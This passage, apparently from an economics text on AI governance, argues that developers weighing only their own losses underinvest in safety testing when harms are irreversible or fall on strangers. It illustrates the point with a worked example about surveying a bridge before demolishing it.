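Economists and Mitnick agree that a principal should stop buying oversight once it costs more than it saves. In the earlier inspection example, the council stopped at four hours a week because it ignored the damage to drivers from other towns. An AI developer that compares the cost of another safety test with only its own expected losses will make the same mistake. Competition makes this mistake worse, because the developer loses sales if it delays a month, and the people at risk get no share of those sales.

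The drivers could bill the council, but people harmed by an AI system may not know which system was responsible, and its developer may have no assets in their country. They also never agreed to the risk. A shareholder who accepts some waste by managers pays less for the shares in return, but a stranger who loses their savings in an attack by somebody else's agent gets nothing.

Irreversible harm is a separate problem that arises even when the principal bears the whole loss. Suppose the council can save 100 by demolishing an old bridge. There is a 2 per cent chance that the bridge is vital to the ambulance service, in which case losing it would cost 2,000. A survey costing 5 would show whether the bridge is vital.

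| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Demolish now, if nobody can rebuild the bridge | 60 |
| Survey first, and demolish only if it is safe | 93 |
| Demolish now, if the council could put the bridge back for 100 | 98 |

If the council could easily rebuild the bridge, it should accept the occasional mistake and save the cost of the survey. Otherwise, it should pay for the survey, even though demolishing at once looks profitable on average. So the right amount of checking depends on whether somebody can undo the mistake as well as on how likely it is.

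Tolerating deviation also works because the principal learns from it. The council sees patches fail every winter and can adjust its inspections. A rare disaster gives no such warning. Even after a system completes 200 trials without a catastrophe, its developer cannot be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one is below 1 per cent per trial. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years, and if the harm is permanent, the principal learns of the problem too late to correct it.

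Society can still accept some risk from AI. A council that demanded a survey before its agent rescheduled a bus would soon stop using the agent, and the controls themselves can fail. Mistakes are acceptable in exchange for useful work when the principal bears the loss and can correct them. When harm is permanent or falls on strangers, society should not rely on the developer's own calculation, because it leaves out most of the loss. Törnberg argues that people should decide which risks are acceptable, and that they should be accountable to those affected. For the most dangerous systems, that would mean letting someone other than the developer refuse permission before the system runs.
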